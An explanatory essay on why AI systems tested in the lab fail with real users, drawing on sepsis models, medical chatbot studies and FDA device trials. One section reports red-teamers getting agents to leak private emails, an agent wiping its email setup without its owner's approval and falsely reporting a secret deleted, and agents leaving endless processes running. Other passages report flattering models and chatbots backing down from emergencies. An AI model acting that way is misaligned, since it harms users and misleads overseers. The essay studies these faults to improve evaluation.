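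In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 of the university's hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

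Some of the gap came from how Epic tested the model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This method gives the model credit for finding patients whom doctors have already found. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the start of sepsis differently. The office assistant's developers would make a similar mistake if they counted a payment as correct whenever a clerk had approved it, since clerks also miss forged invoices.

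### Different inputs

Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the same sepsis model at nine hospitals, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital could not have used any single field result to predict how well the model would work for its own patients.

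Patel and colleagues pooled outside studies of five of Epic's prediction tools and compared them with the company's own figures.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

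The deterioration tool's performance barely dropped, so a large drop is common but not inevitable. Some of the outside studies covered unusual groups, such as cancer patients only. A developer's figure shouldn't be expected to hold for people the tool was never tested on, which is a reason to test it on the people who will use it.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had tuned it. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version at every site. However, the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's alert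 threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses too many alerts. Even with the right threshold for each site, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

### Different equipment and workflow

The second version's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital unless staff have a blood count result, so the same model is less useful at hospitals that run the test more slowly. Its AUC doesn't reflect this limitation because Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no result. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the cases it can score at Michigan, it catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

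Google had a similar problem with software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Rejecting a blurred image is sensible in a laboratory, but in these clinics it could mean telling a patient to travel to a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong.

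The software did better in a later study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), who ran it at nine Thai primary care sites as part of the national screening programme. It was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists. The software could evidently read usable photographs, and the earlier difficulty was largely in getting them. Similarly, an AI office assistant might read clean PDF invoices just as well but struggle at a firm that photographs its paper invoices on a phone.

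### Conditions that change

A system can also pass a fair test in the right place and then fail because conditions there change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the first Epic model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first Covid-19 patient. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after its nurses complained.

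The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the increase was probably justified because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, leaving sicker patients. But nurses had to deal with the extra alerts whether or not the alerts were correct. That month, having someone at Michigan with the power to turn the model off mattered more than the model's original test results.

AI agents face another kind of change, because the company that supplies the underlying model replaces it every few months. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because they had fitted their agents' instructions and tests to the old ones, and an upgrade could break an agent even if the new model was better in general.

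### Systems that nobody uses

A product can fail in the field even if it makes no mistakes there. Between 2020 and 2024, the AI in Health and Care Award put more than £100 million into AI products for Britain's National Health Service. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* describes an evaluation of software for analysing chest images. The evaluators planned a trial at eight hospital sites, four with the software and four without, but recruited only two. Those two sites sent fewer images than expected, and the evaluators learned that clinicians were not using the results to treat patients.

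The evaluators replaced the trial with a survey asking 60 clinicians what they would do with the software's output, and a comparison of that output with past clinical decisions. Such a study can show whether the software agrees with doctors, but not whether patients do better, which the original trial was meant to test.

Low use also makes a system look safer than it is. If a firm's clerks ignore the office assistant and pay the bills themselves, a month without a wrong payment is evidence of the clerks' accuracy, not the assistant's. To interpret an agent's error count, developers need to count how many tasks it completed and how often people acted on its output. People who do use an agent may cause a different kind of failure by making requests in ways its developers never expected.

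### What is known about AI products and agents

The NHS award is a poor source of attrition rates for AI. It had four phases: design and feasibility testing, clinical validation, a first real-world deployment, and use at several sites with an independent evaluation. Products were assigned to a phase according to how ready they were, so they did not all start in the first one. NHS England's account covers the 13 products in the last phase from the first two rounds, and does not give the number that moved from one phase to the next.

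Evidence is hard to get at the last stage. When the reviewers collected their material in 2022 and early 2023, only four of the 13 evaluations had interim results. Some sites had declined to use the product or take part, and others supplied data too poor to analyse. Some evaluators measured a different accuracy from the one the company had reported. NHS England now recommends allowing at least two years for an evaluation across several sites, which is longer than most AI models stay current.

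For agents, the best information comes from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 people building agents between July and October 2025 and concentrated on 86 systems already in pilots or production. These agents were tightly limited. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Just over half of the systems served the company's own employees. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed task set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use.

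Short tasks and human checks may be what gets agents into production, and several teams said they had restricted their agents for this reason. But the main analysis covers only agents that reached production, so it doesn't show whether the abandoned ones were just as restricted. If they were, the restrictions made no difference. The analysis also doesn't show what share of agents were abandoned. The agents ran on models from 2025, and today's models can work unaided for much longer, so developers may now allow more steps than these figures suggest.

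### The 95% and 40% claims

Two often-quoted numbers appear to supply the missing attrition rate. The first, that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that the NANDA initiative at the MIT Media Lab published in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid growth in revenue while most had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. By that definition, an assistant that saved a clerk two hours a week without changing the firm's accounts would be a failure, while one that rapidly raised revenue would be a success even if it occasionally paid the wrong supplier.

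The sample was small, and accounts of it differ. The report describes interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 leaders, while Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. A bigger problem is that the 95% failure rate includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. On these figures, 75% of the organisations that ran a pilot did not reach successful use. Investors nevertheless took the 95% figure as a verdict on AI as a whole, which, as Fortune pointed out three days after its first article, wasn't quite what the research had found.

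The second claim, that more than 40% of agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027, is a forecast made in June 2025 by Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology. It can't be checked yet. The press release cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents (61% reported some investment), but the poll didn't cover cancellations. Gartner expects projects to end because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls, and only the last of these has much to do with safety. It also believes that many vendors sell ordinary chatbots and automation as agents, so some of the cancelled projects may not involve an agent.

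Gartner later asked about actual experience in an October 2025 survey of marketing technology leaders. Of those with agents in pilots or production, 45% said that vendors' agents fell short of the business performance promised. The survey covered only one line of work, and half of the leaders also said that their own organisations weren't technically ready for agents. Disappointing results are evidently common, but none of these figures measures the chance that an agent which passed its sandbox tests will turn out to be unsafe or unreliable in use, so a developer shouldn't put any of them into the calculation above.

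### A weak test or a working gate

Even an accurate attrition rate would not show how good a laboratory test is. In the worked example, the test rejects 450 of 1,000 candidates, and 51% of those it passes fail in the field. The stricter version, which passes only 10% of unfit agents, rejects 660, and 21% of those it passes fail in the field. The better test has the higher attrition rate in the laboratory, so a developer can judge a test only by how the systems it passes perform in the field.

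Drug development shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in an early test's pass rate. Chancellor reports that success in Phase I fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop it sooner if they find none. He argues that an effective early stop deserves as much celebration as an approval. But if better screening were the only change, a larger share of the remaining drugs should have passed Phases II and III, and those rates fell as well. Chancellor suggests that companies have used up the easier targets and are taking on harder diseases. Better screening in Phase I and weaker candidates could together explain the lower success rates in all three phases.

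The records also omit every case in which the test rejects an agent that would have worked. In the example, this happens to 30 agents, and nobody finds out because the rejected agents are never used. To learn how often the test makes this error, a developer has to let some borderline rejects into a later stage, with little authority and close supervision.

Low attrition is no better a sign of quality, because it may mean that nobody is checking. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without first validating them on their own patients. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first Epic model this way. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better version.

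## What unfamiliar users reveal that developers miss

The office assistant's developers have used it every day for months, so they are poor judges of how it will work for a firm that has never seen it. An unfamiliar user is someone who did not help build the agent and was not coached in using it. These users find faults partly because they try more things, but mostly because they lack knowledge that the developers now use without noticing.

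### How outsiders find faults

Developers learn which requests work and stop making the others. Suppose the assistant once paid a disputed bill when told to "pay everything due this week". Its developers started writing "pay the approved invoices due by Friday" instead, and eventually forgot why. They probably wrote their test tasks in the same careful style. A clerk at the new firm who types the original request will expose the fault.

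Outsiders also leave out facts that the agent needs. A clerk writes "pay Harlow" because everyone in the office knows that Harlow changed banks last month and that its second invoice was a duplicate. A colleague would have understood, but the assistant has only the old bank details and two unpaid invoices. Leading questions, such as "This one's fine to pay, right?", can also draw a model into agreeing with the user. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examines both missing context and leading questions in real conversations in which people asked chatbots about their health.

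A user may misread what the assistant writes or trust it too much. A hurried user can mistake "payment prepared" for "payment sent". If the assistant reports "no issues found" because the figures on an invoice add up, a clerk may think the assistant has also checked the bank details. The developers know what each message covers because they wrote the checks behind it. Knowing the subject protects users only partly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model's advice. Their invitations did not mention that the model was wrong on some of the questions. The advice made the physicians more accurate overall but also led to false reliance on the model. If the researchers had warned them about the errors, as a developer might warn a friendly tester, the study would have revealed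 much less about that reliance.

People also use an agent for tasks that nobody planned for. A firm that adopted the assistant to pay invoices may ask it to chase late payers, draft a redundancy letter or use its existing access to everyone's calendar to work out who has been off sick. A sensible employee might make any of these requests without misusing the assistant, but the sandbox contained no such tasks.

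Finally, other people send the agent material that its user never sees. Fraudsters may send prompt injections to the office assistant's mailbox, but ordinary suppliers can also cause trouble, for example by replying to an old thread with a new invoice or forwarding an email chain in which somebody else's manager wrote "please pay this today". A developer who plays both the clerk and the supplier in a test may miss these problems because they always know whose instruction counts.

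### Why recruits must be renewed

*Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* describes how the first outsiders on a medical project, the clinicians who help with development, usually become the system's early adopters. They then become partners in the final evaluation, where they explain the system to colleagues and persuade them to join the trial. This is a good way to get a hospital to adopt the system, but by then the evaluators know its quirks and are teaching them to the newcomers. The article also warns that companies short of money and time may skip formal usability testing.

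After a month, the clerk at the office assistant's first firm will also have learned to include the invoice number and to double-check anything from Harlow. Wrong payments will become rarer, and the developers may credit the agent for an improvement that came from what the clerk learned.

Suppose a later stage has 30 experienced clerks, whose tasks go wrong 1% of the time, and 10 new ones, whose tasks go wrong 5% of the time. If they all do the same amount of work, the overall error rate is 2%. Without the new clerks it would be 1%. At general release nearly everyone is new, so the 5% rate matters most, and a developer who kept the same friendly firms throughout would never see it.

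Each stage therefore needs new users, and developers should report results from those users' first weeks separately. Developers should also count requests for help as results, because a support engineer who explains how to word an instruction to the agent has coached the user. Experienced clerks remain useful for studying faults that take time to develop. A clerk who checked every payment in the first week may check none by the twelfth, after seeing hundreds of correct ones.

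### The Oxford study of medical advice

The most thorough measurement of how unfamiliar users change a system's performance comes from chatbots that give medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) compared how well language models handled medical cases alone with how well members of the public handled the same cases with the models' help.

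Three doctors wrote ten cases from everyday life, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each case until they agreed on the right response, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that a person should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in the late summer and autumn of 2024 and gave each of them up to two cases. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

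| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

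Participants with a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Without a control group, the study would have shown only that people got many cases wrong, perhaps because the cases were hard. The office assistant's developers could make a similar comparison by asking some of the firm's clerks to keep paying invoices by hand.

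The exchange broke down in two places. First, the models often did not receive the facts they needed. When given the whole case, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation they did so only about two-thirds of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

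The second breakdown was that participants left roughly half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions in the final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The models were partly to blame. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would recognise as important but most patients would not. A clerk might just as easily leave "new" out of "new bank details" when instructing the office assistant, and that omission might matter as much. In another conversation, a model recommended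 both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

To check whether a cheaper test would have predicted these results, the team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 further conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. Their results also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

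Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which cases people would find hardest. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a case, people scored only two to three points higher on level of care, with wide uncertainty. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. Questions from medical licensing exams were no better as a guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20%.

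The participants were paid £2.25 to act out written cases and weren't in pain or afraid. Real patients might do better, because they know more about their symptoms than a written case can convey, or worse, because they are frightened. The researchers also replaced 98 participants after technical faults stopped the models from responding. That was reasonable in a study of communication, but a trial of an agent should count such cases as failures, because a firm whose payment system hangs can't be replaced with another firm.

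### Whether newer models close the gap

All three models in the Oxford study are now old. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the models behind ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions and that the one tested was no longer in use. Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they consider it unclear whether real users will benefit or whether the gap between how the models perform alone and how they perform with users will grow.

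Much of the later evidence again leaves out the user. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a comparison of how well ChatGPT models judge whether a person needs medical care. None of the 13 cases that people could treat themselves was answered correctly by every model in every run. Only a few models, including GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment. Marvin Kopka, one of the researchers, concluded that newer models do not automatically give patients better answers.

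Those models erred towards too much caution, while the Oxford participants tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were, whether or not they used a model. The cases and models differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a developer who saw only the first result might make its model less cautious and worsen its users' tendency to underestimate urgency.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that tests without users can also produce different results depending on how researchers ask the question. It re-examines an earlier finding that a model had underrated 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 33 of 64 answers, and the 64 covered only four cases, each in 16 versions.

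The closest thing to a replication with people is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared help from a language model with an ordinary internet search and had 6,360 participants, almost five times as many as the Oxford study. The trial finished in July 2025, but its registry entry gives no results. For now, the claim that better models have solved the problem is based mainly on the kind of test that failed to reveal it.

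### Twenty researchers and six live agents

The Oxford participants used chatbots, which could only give advice. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an owner who controlled it. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

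The twenty testers were AI researchers, some of them from the laboratory that had set up the agents. They resembled strangers emailing the assistant with requests more than they resembled accounts clerks. Many of their attempts worked. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent he did not own to send him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to him. Another agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, so a developer who tested only that request would have recorded a pass. But when asked to forward the whole email, the agent sent everything, including the number, bank details and medical information.

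In another case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing an invented password. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails. After she made more requests, it wiped its entire local email setup with her approval but not its owner's, and reported that the secret was deleted. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

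Some requests that didn't look hostile still caused trouble. One agent, asked to watch a file for changes, started two background programs that would have run forever, then reported that the setup was complete. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept doing so for at least nine days. A clerk could easily make either request to the office assistant without knowing that anything was still running.

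Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches, but they did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. The agents also resisted several attacks, including a request to help forge the sender of an email. The agents' software was at an early stage and their owners had set hardly any limits, so a more careful developer should do better. Still, twenty people found all these weaknesses in only two weeks, so a developer can run a similar exercise before the first user trial, provided it protects outsiders. In this study, one agent published a post naming six researchers who had not agreed to it.

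### Running the same tasks with and without people

A developer can run the same tasks with people and with a script to find out how much of a failure comes from the way people use a system. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to do this on a large scale. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a tool to their work. They argue that most tests treat this variation as noise, although it is one of the main things a buyer needs to know about.

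In FRAME's design, thousands of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with a commercial AI system however they like, and automated scripts take the same system through the same tasks. The software logs whether participants used or overrode the system's output, how many steps they took, and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants also describe what happened, including where they got confused or gave up. In most human testing of language models, people choose which of two answers they prefer, which would not reveal that a clerk had stopped using the assistant in the second week.

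People and a language model then label the results from the scripts and the participants, using the same criteria. If the scripts complete a payment task and the participants don't, the problem lies in how people and the system interact. If the human and model labels for a session differ, the automatic scoring may be missing something, and the developer should be wary of relying on it elsewhere.

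FRAME has published a plan but no results yet. Its participants will work on substitute tasks that cannot hurt them, so it won't show how people behave when their own money is at stake. It will also use standing panels, which follow the same people over time to see habits such as overreliance develop. Those people will soon stop being unfamiliar users, so FRAME will need to keep adding new participants to learn how unfamiliar users behave.

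Schwartz previously led a government programme with a similar aim, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in 2024. ARIA has three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its maker claims. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, checks whether its safeguards hold. Field testing examines what happens when people use the system normally.

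One task in ARIA's pilot required a chatbot to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Model testing can show whether the chatbot knows the series and withholds the ending when asked for it in a standard question. Red teamers can try to trick it into revealing the ending. In a field test, a viewer who has seen half a series might ask an innocent question about one character and learn from the answer that she dies. Model testing and red teaming might not include that question. The pilot covered chatbots, but the same three kinds of test apply to agents, which would also need checks on what they did in their tools.

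### How device makers test for use errors

Makers of medical devices have a more established method, human factors validation, which is meant to show that the intended users can operate a device without serious errors in the conditions where they will use it. The US Food and Drug Administration set out its expectations in 2016 guidance, and most of the steps would suit an AI agent.

The maker first identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not done at all. On an infusion pump, setting the dose is a critical task, but changing the screen's brightness probably isn't. For the office assistant, critical tasks would include approving a payment to a changed bank account and stopping the assistant when it starts doing something wrong. Few developers think to test the second task because they already know where the stop button is.

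Participants must represent the people who will use the device, with separate groups where users differ in important ways. A nurse and a patient at home are different users of the same pump, just as an accounts clerk and a business owner who checks the books monthly are different users of the assistant. The maker's employees should not take part, except in the rare cases where they are the only users. Participants receive the training that users will get in practice, or none if most buyers will get none. If there is training, the maker should leave some time between it and the test, because people forget.

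During the test, participants work through realistic tasks while observers watch without helping. The observers record use errors and close calls, in which a participant nearly makes an error but recovers. They do not ask participants to think aloud, because describing each step can change how a person carries it out. Afterwards, they interview participants about what went wrong and what each participant believed was happening. A clerk who approved a forged invoice might give a reason that observers could not have learned from the screen, such as thinking that the green tick beside the invoice meant the bank details were correct.

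The developers then trace each serious error to its cause, rather than just computing a pass rate. If every clerk but one rejects the forged invoice, they still have to find out why one approved it and whether a better design would have prevented that. Recording it as "user error" is not enough. If they change the design, they test the changed part again, because a clearer warning about bank details might hide something else, or people might click through it without reading.

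The method has two weaknesses when applied to agents. Unlike a pump, an agent may respond differently to the same request, so a participant who succeeds once may have been lucky. Observers also choose the tasks, so they will miss uses that nobody planned. A developer needs these sessions to test for the dangers it knows about, and a period of freer use, in which the agent has little authority, to find others.

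### Faults that users like or cannot see

In April 2025, approval from ordinary users helped a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, pass OpenAI's release checks. OpenAI had trained the update using several new signals, including one that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update did well on the company's standard tests and in small live trials, where users appeared to prefer it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on 25 April. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

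In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had been wrong to go ahead on the basis of the users' response. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery, so the experts had no measurement to support their unease against the favourable ratings. The company also thought that the new training signals had weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was not quantitative.

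Outsiders still helped after the release by posting examples of the model praising absurd and dangerous plans. But the small trials had collected preferences, and a person who has just heard that their idea is brilliant has little reason to click thumbs-down, because the harm comes later, if they act on it. The Oxford study found a milder version of this problem with an earlier GPT-4o. Participants who had used it were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though it had not helped them choose the right care.

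*SIM-UT* (2026) describes a more dangerous kind of agreement in three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots recognised emergencies but backed down when users minimised their symptoms. This behaviour would have scored well on user satisfaction, because users got the reassurance they wanted. The researchers found the fault with simulated users modelled on each service's actual users, and with scoring criteria that clinicians had helped to write. Simulated users can evidently expose some failures that real users would miss, if their designers know what to look for.

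Other faults escape users because the evidence is out of their sight. The following examples are for the office assistant.

| Fault | Why the clerk may not notice | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It reports an email as deleted when it is not | The message on the screen looks the same either way | Comparing its reports with the mailbox itself |
| It overlooks an invoice | Nothing appears on the screen | An accountant's own list of what was due |
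| It sends private data to a stranger | The reply goes to somebody else | Security testers posing as strangers |
| It applies the wrong tax rate | The figure looks plausible | Review by a tax specialist |
| It agrees to a bad payment plan | Agreement is welcome | Test requests in which the clerk is wrong |

Experts must therefore keep testing after the first users arrive, and developers should ask the two groups different questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) did this with models' answers to 30 health questions that people had posted online. Five physicians rated the answers' accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated whether they were easy to understand, trustworthy and possible to act on. Laypeople can't tell whether a dose is safe, but they can judge better than physicians whether a frightened parent would understand the instructions.

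Users' ratings and expert review can also agree. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the agent more often felt prepared and satisfied. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found the agent's more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe. Their review makes the users' favourable ratings much more convincing, but people who feel prepared do not necessarily have better appointments.

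A trial of the office assistant should count the clerk's corrections as well as the emergency stops, because those corrections will disappear once the assistant works alone. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons fixed in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which covered one hospital and had no comparison group, but it still shows that counting only the stops would miss these corrections.

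Experts can be misled too, as the physicians in the false-reliance study were. An accountant who sees the assistant's proposed payment first may look for reasons to accept it. It is safer for the accountant to work out the right payment from the original documents and write it down before comparing it with what the assistant did.

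## How medical devices move from bench tests to patients

Human factors validation is only one of the tests that device makers must run. Before a company can sell a new high-risk device in the United States, it tests the device on the bench and in animals, then in a few patients, and then in many more. People outside the company review the evidence before each study in patients. The first patient study can begin before anyone has shown that the device works, so the process is a useful model for an agent's first user trial.

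### Permission to study a device in people

Suppose a company designs a heart valve that a doctor can insert through a blood vessel, without opening the chest. Because a faulty valve can kill, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would put the device in the highest of its three risk classes. The table shows the route such a device usually takes. The patient numbers are typical sizes, not legal limits.

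| Stage | Evidence needed to start it | Who allows it | People exposed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench and animal tests | A design and an intended use | The company | None | Is there a foreseeable reason not to try it in a person? |
| Early feasibility study | All earlier test results, and good reason to accept the risks | The FDA and a review board at each hospital | Fewer than ten at first | Does the design work in the body, and what should change? |
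| Larger feasibility study | Early results in patients and a nearly final design | The same | A few dozen | Is it promising enough for a full trial, and how should that trial run? |
| Pivotal trial | A settled design and a statistical plan | The same | Often several hundred | Is it safe and effective for this use? |
| General use | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | The FDA | Every patient who receives it | Which rare or late harms did the trials miss? |

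In the bench tests, engineers open and close the valve hundreds of millions of times to see how it wears. The company then needs an investigational device exemption (IDE), which permits it to use an unapproved device in a study. The full procedure applies to "significant risk" devices, which could seriously harm a patient. The US National Institutes of Health guide *Investigational Device Exemption Applications and Pre Submissions* (2023) advises companies to request a meeting with the FDA before they apply, so that they can revise their plans first. According to the FDA's *IDE approval process*, an application counts as approved 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency has said otherwise. At each hospital, an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, must also approve the study.

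At this point, the FDA's *IDE Application* requires the company to show that the study is scientifically sound and that there is reason to believe the valve will be effective. There must also be reason to believe that the expected benefits to patients and the importance of what the study will teach outweigh the risks to those patients. A valve that lasted well on the bench and worked in sheep might meet this standard. The standard for approval is much higher, because it requires reasonable assurance that the valve is safe and effective in people, which only results from patients can give.

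Because knowledge counts as a benefit, the FDA can turn down a badly designed study even if the valve being tested is promising. Such a study would put patients at risk without producing any knowledge, like the pilot in Tewari's model from which the firm learns nothing. US federal regulations (eCFR) list unsound design, inadequate consent, and reason to believe that the device doesn't work among the grounds for refusing or ending a study.

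eCFR's *Report of prior investigations* also requires the company to report all earlier laboratory, animal and clinical tests, with copies of any unfavourable results, published or not. The office assistant's developers could do the same by giving the first firm records of every failed sandbox run, including those of versions they abandoned. The firm would then know whether the 2,000 tasks without an unauthorised payment were typical or the best of 20 attempts.

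### From a few patients to general use

An early feasibility study is for questions that further bench or animal tests could not practically answer. The FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs) for Early Feasibility Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2013) covers devices whose design may still change. A doctor might find, for example, that a valve works but the tube that delivers it is too stiff to steer round a bend. The company can alter the tube before the doctor treats the next patient, and for some smaller changes it only has to notify the FDA within five days.

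The FDA accepts less laboratory evidence for an early feasibility study than for a larger one, since a long durability test is of little use on a part that the company may soon redesign. In return, the company has to protect patients in other ways, such as using only experienced doctors and watching each patient closely before treating the next. Similarly, the assistant's developers can begin a first trial without knowing exactly how often it makes wrong payments, if they have tested for the payment errors they can foresee and someone is there to catch the rest.

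The larger feasibility study uses a nearly final design and gives the company information it needs to plan the pivotal trial, such as how often complications occur and which results to measure. The pivotal trial then tests the final design in a defined group of patients, often against the existing treatment. Some devices skip a stage. For example, a company that already sells a similar valve may know enough to go straight to a pivotal trial.

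If the pivotal trial succeeds, the company applies for premarket approval, and the FDA sometimes consults outside experts before deciding. Approval covers a stated use, such as treating patients who are too frail for open surgery. After approval, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that the valve may have caused, and the FDA can require more studies. These reports and studies matter because a trial with 500 patients has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 5,000.

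### The IDEAL stages for surgery

No regulator approves a new operation, and its results depend partly on the surgeon's skill. Researchers who met at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009 developed a set of stages for evaluating new operations, called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study). *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) updated the framework and described a version for devices.

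Before treating the first patient, researchers should have done every study that could prevent a predictable harm. According to a summary from BMJ (2023), the Idea stage then involves fewer than ten carefully chosen patients and very few surgeons. In the Development stage, a small team treats a few tens of patients, usually at one hospital, and adjusts the operation until it finds nothing more to improve. The Exploration stage commonly involves more than 100 patients and several hospitals, and tests whether other surgeons can learn the operation. The Assessment stage compares the operation with the best current treatment in a randomised trial. In the last stage, a registry (a shared record of patients and their results) tracks rare and late problems.

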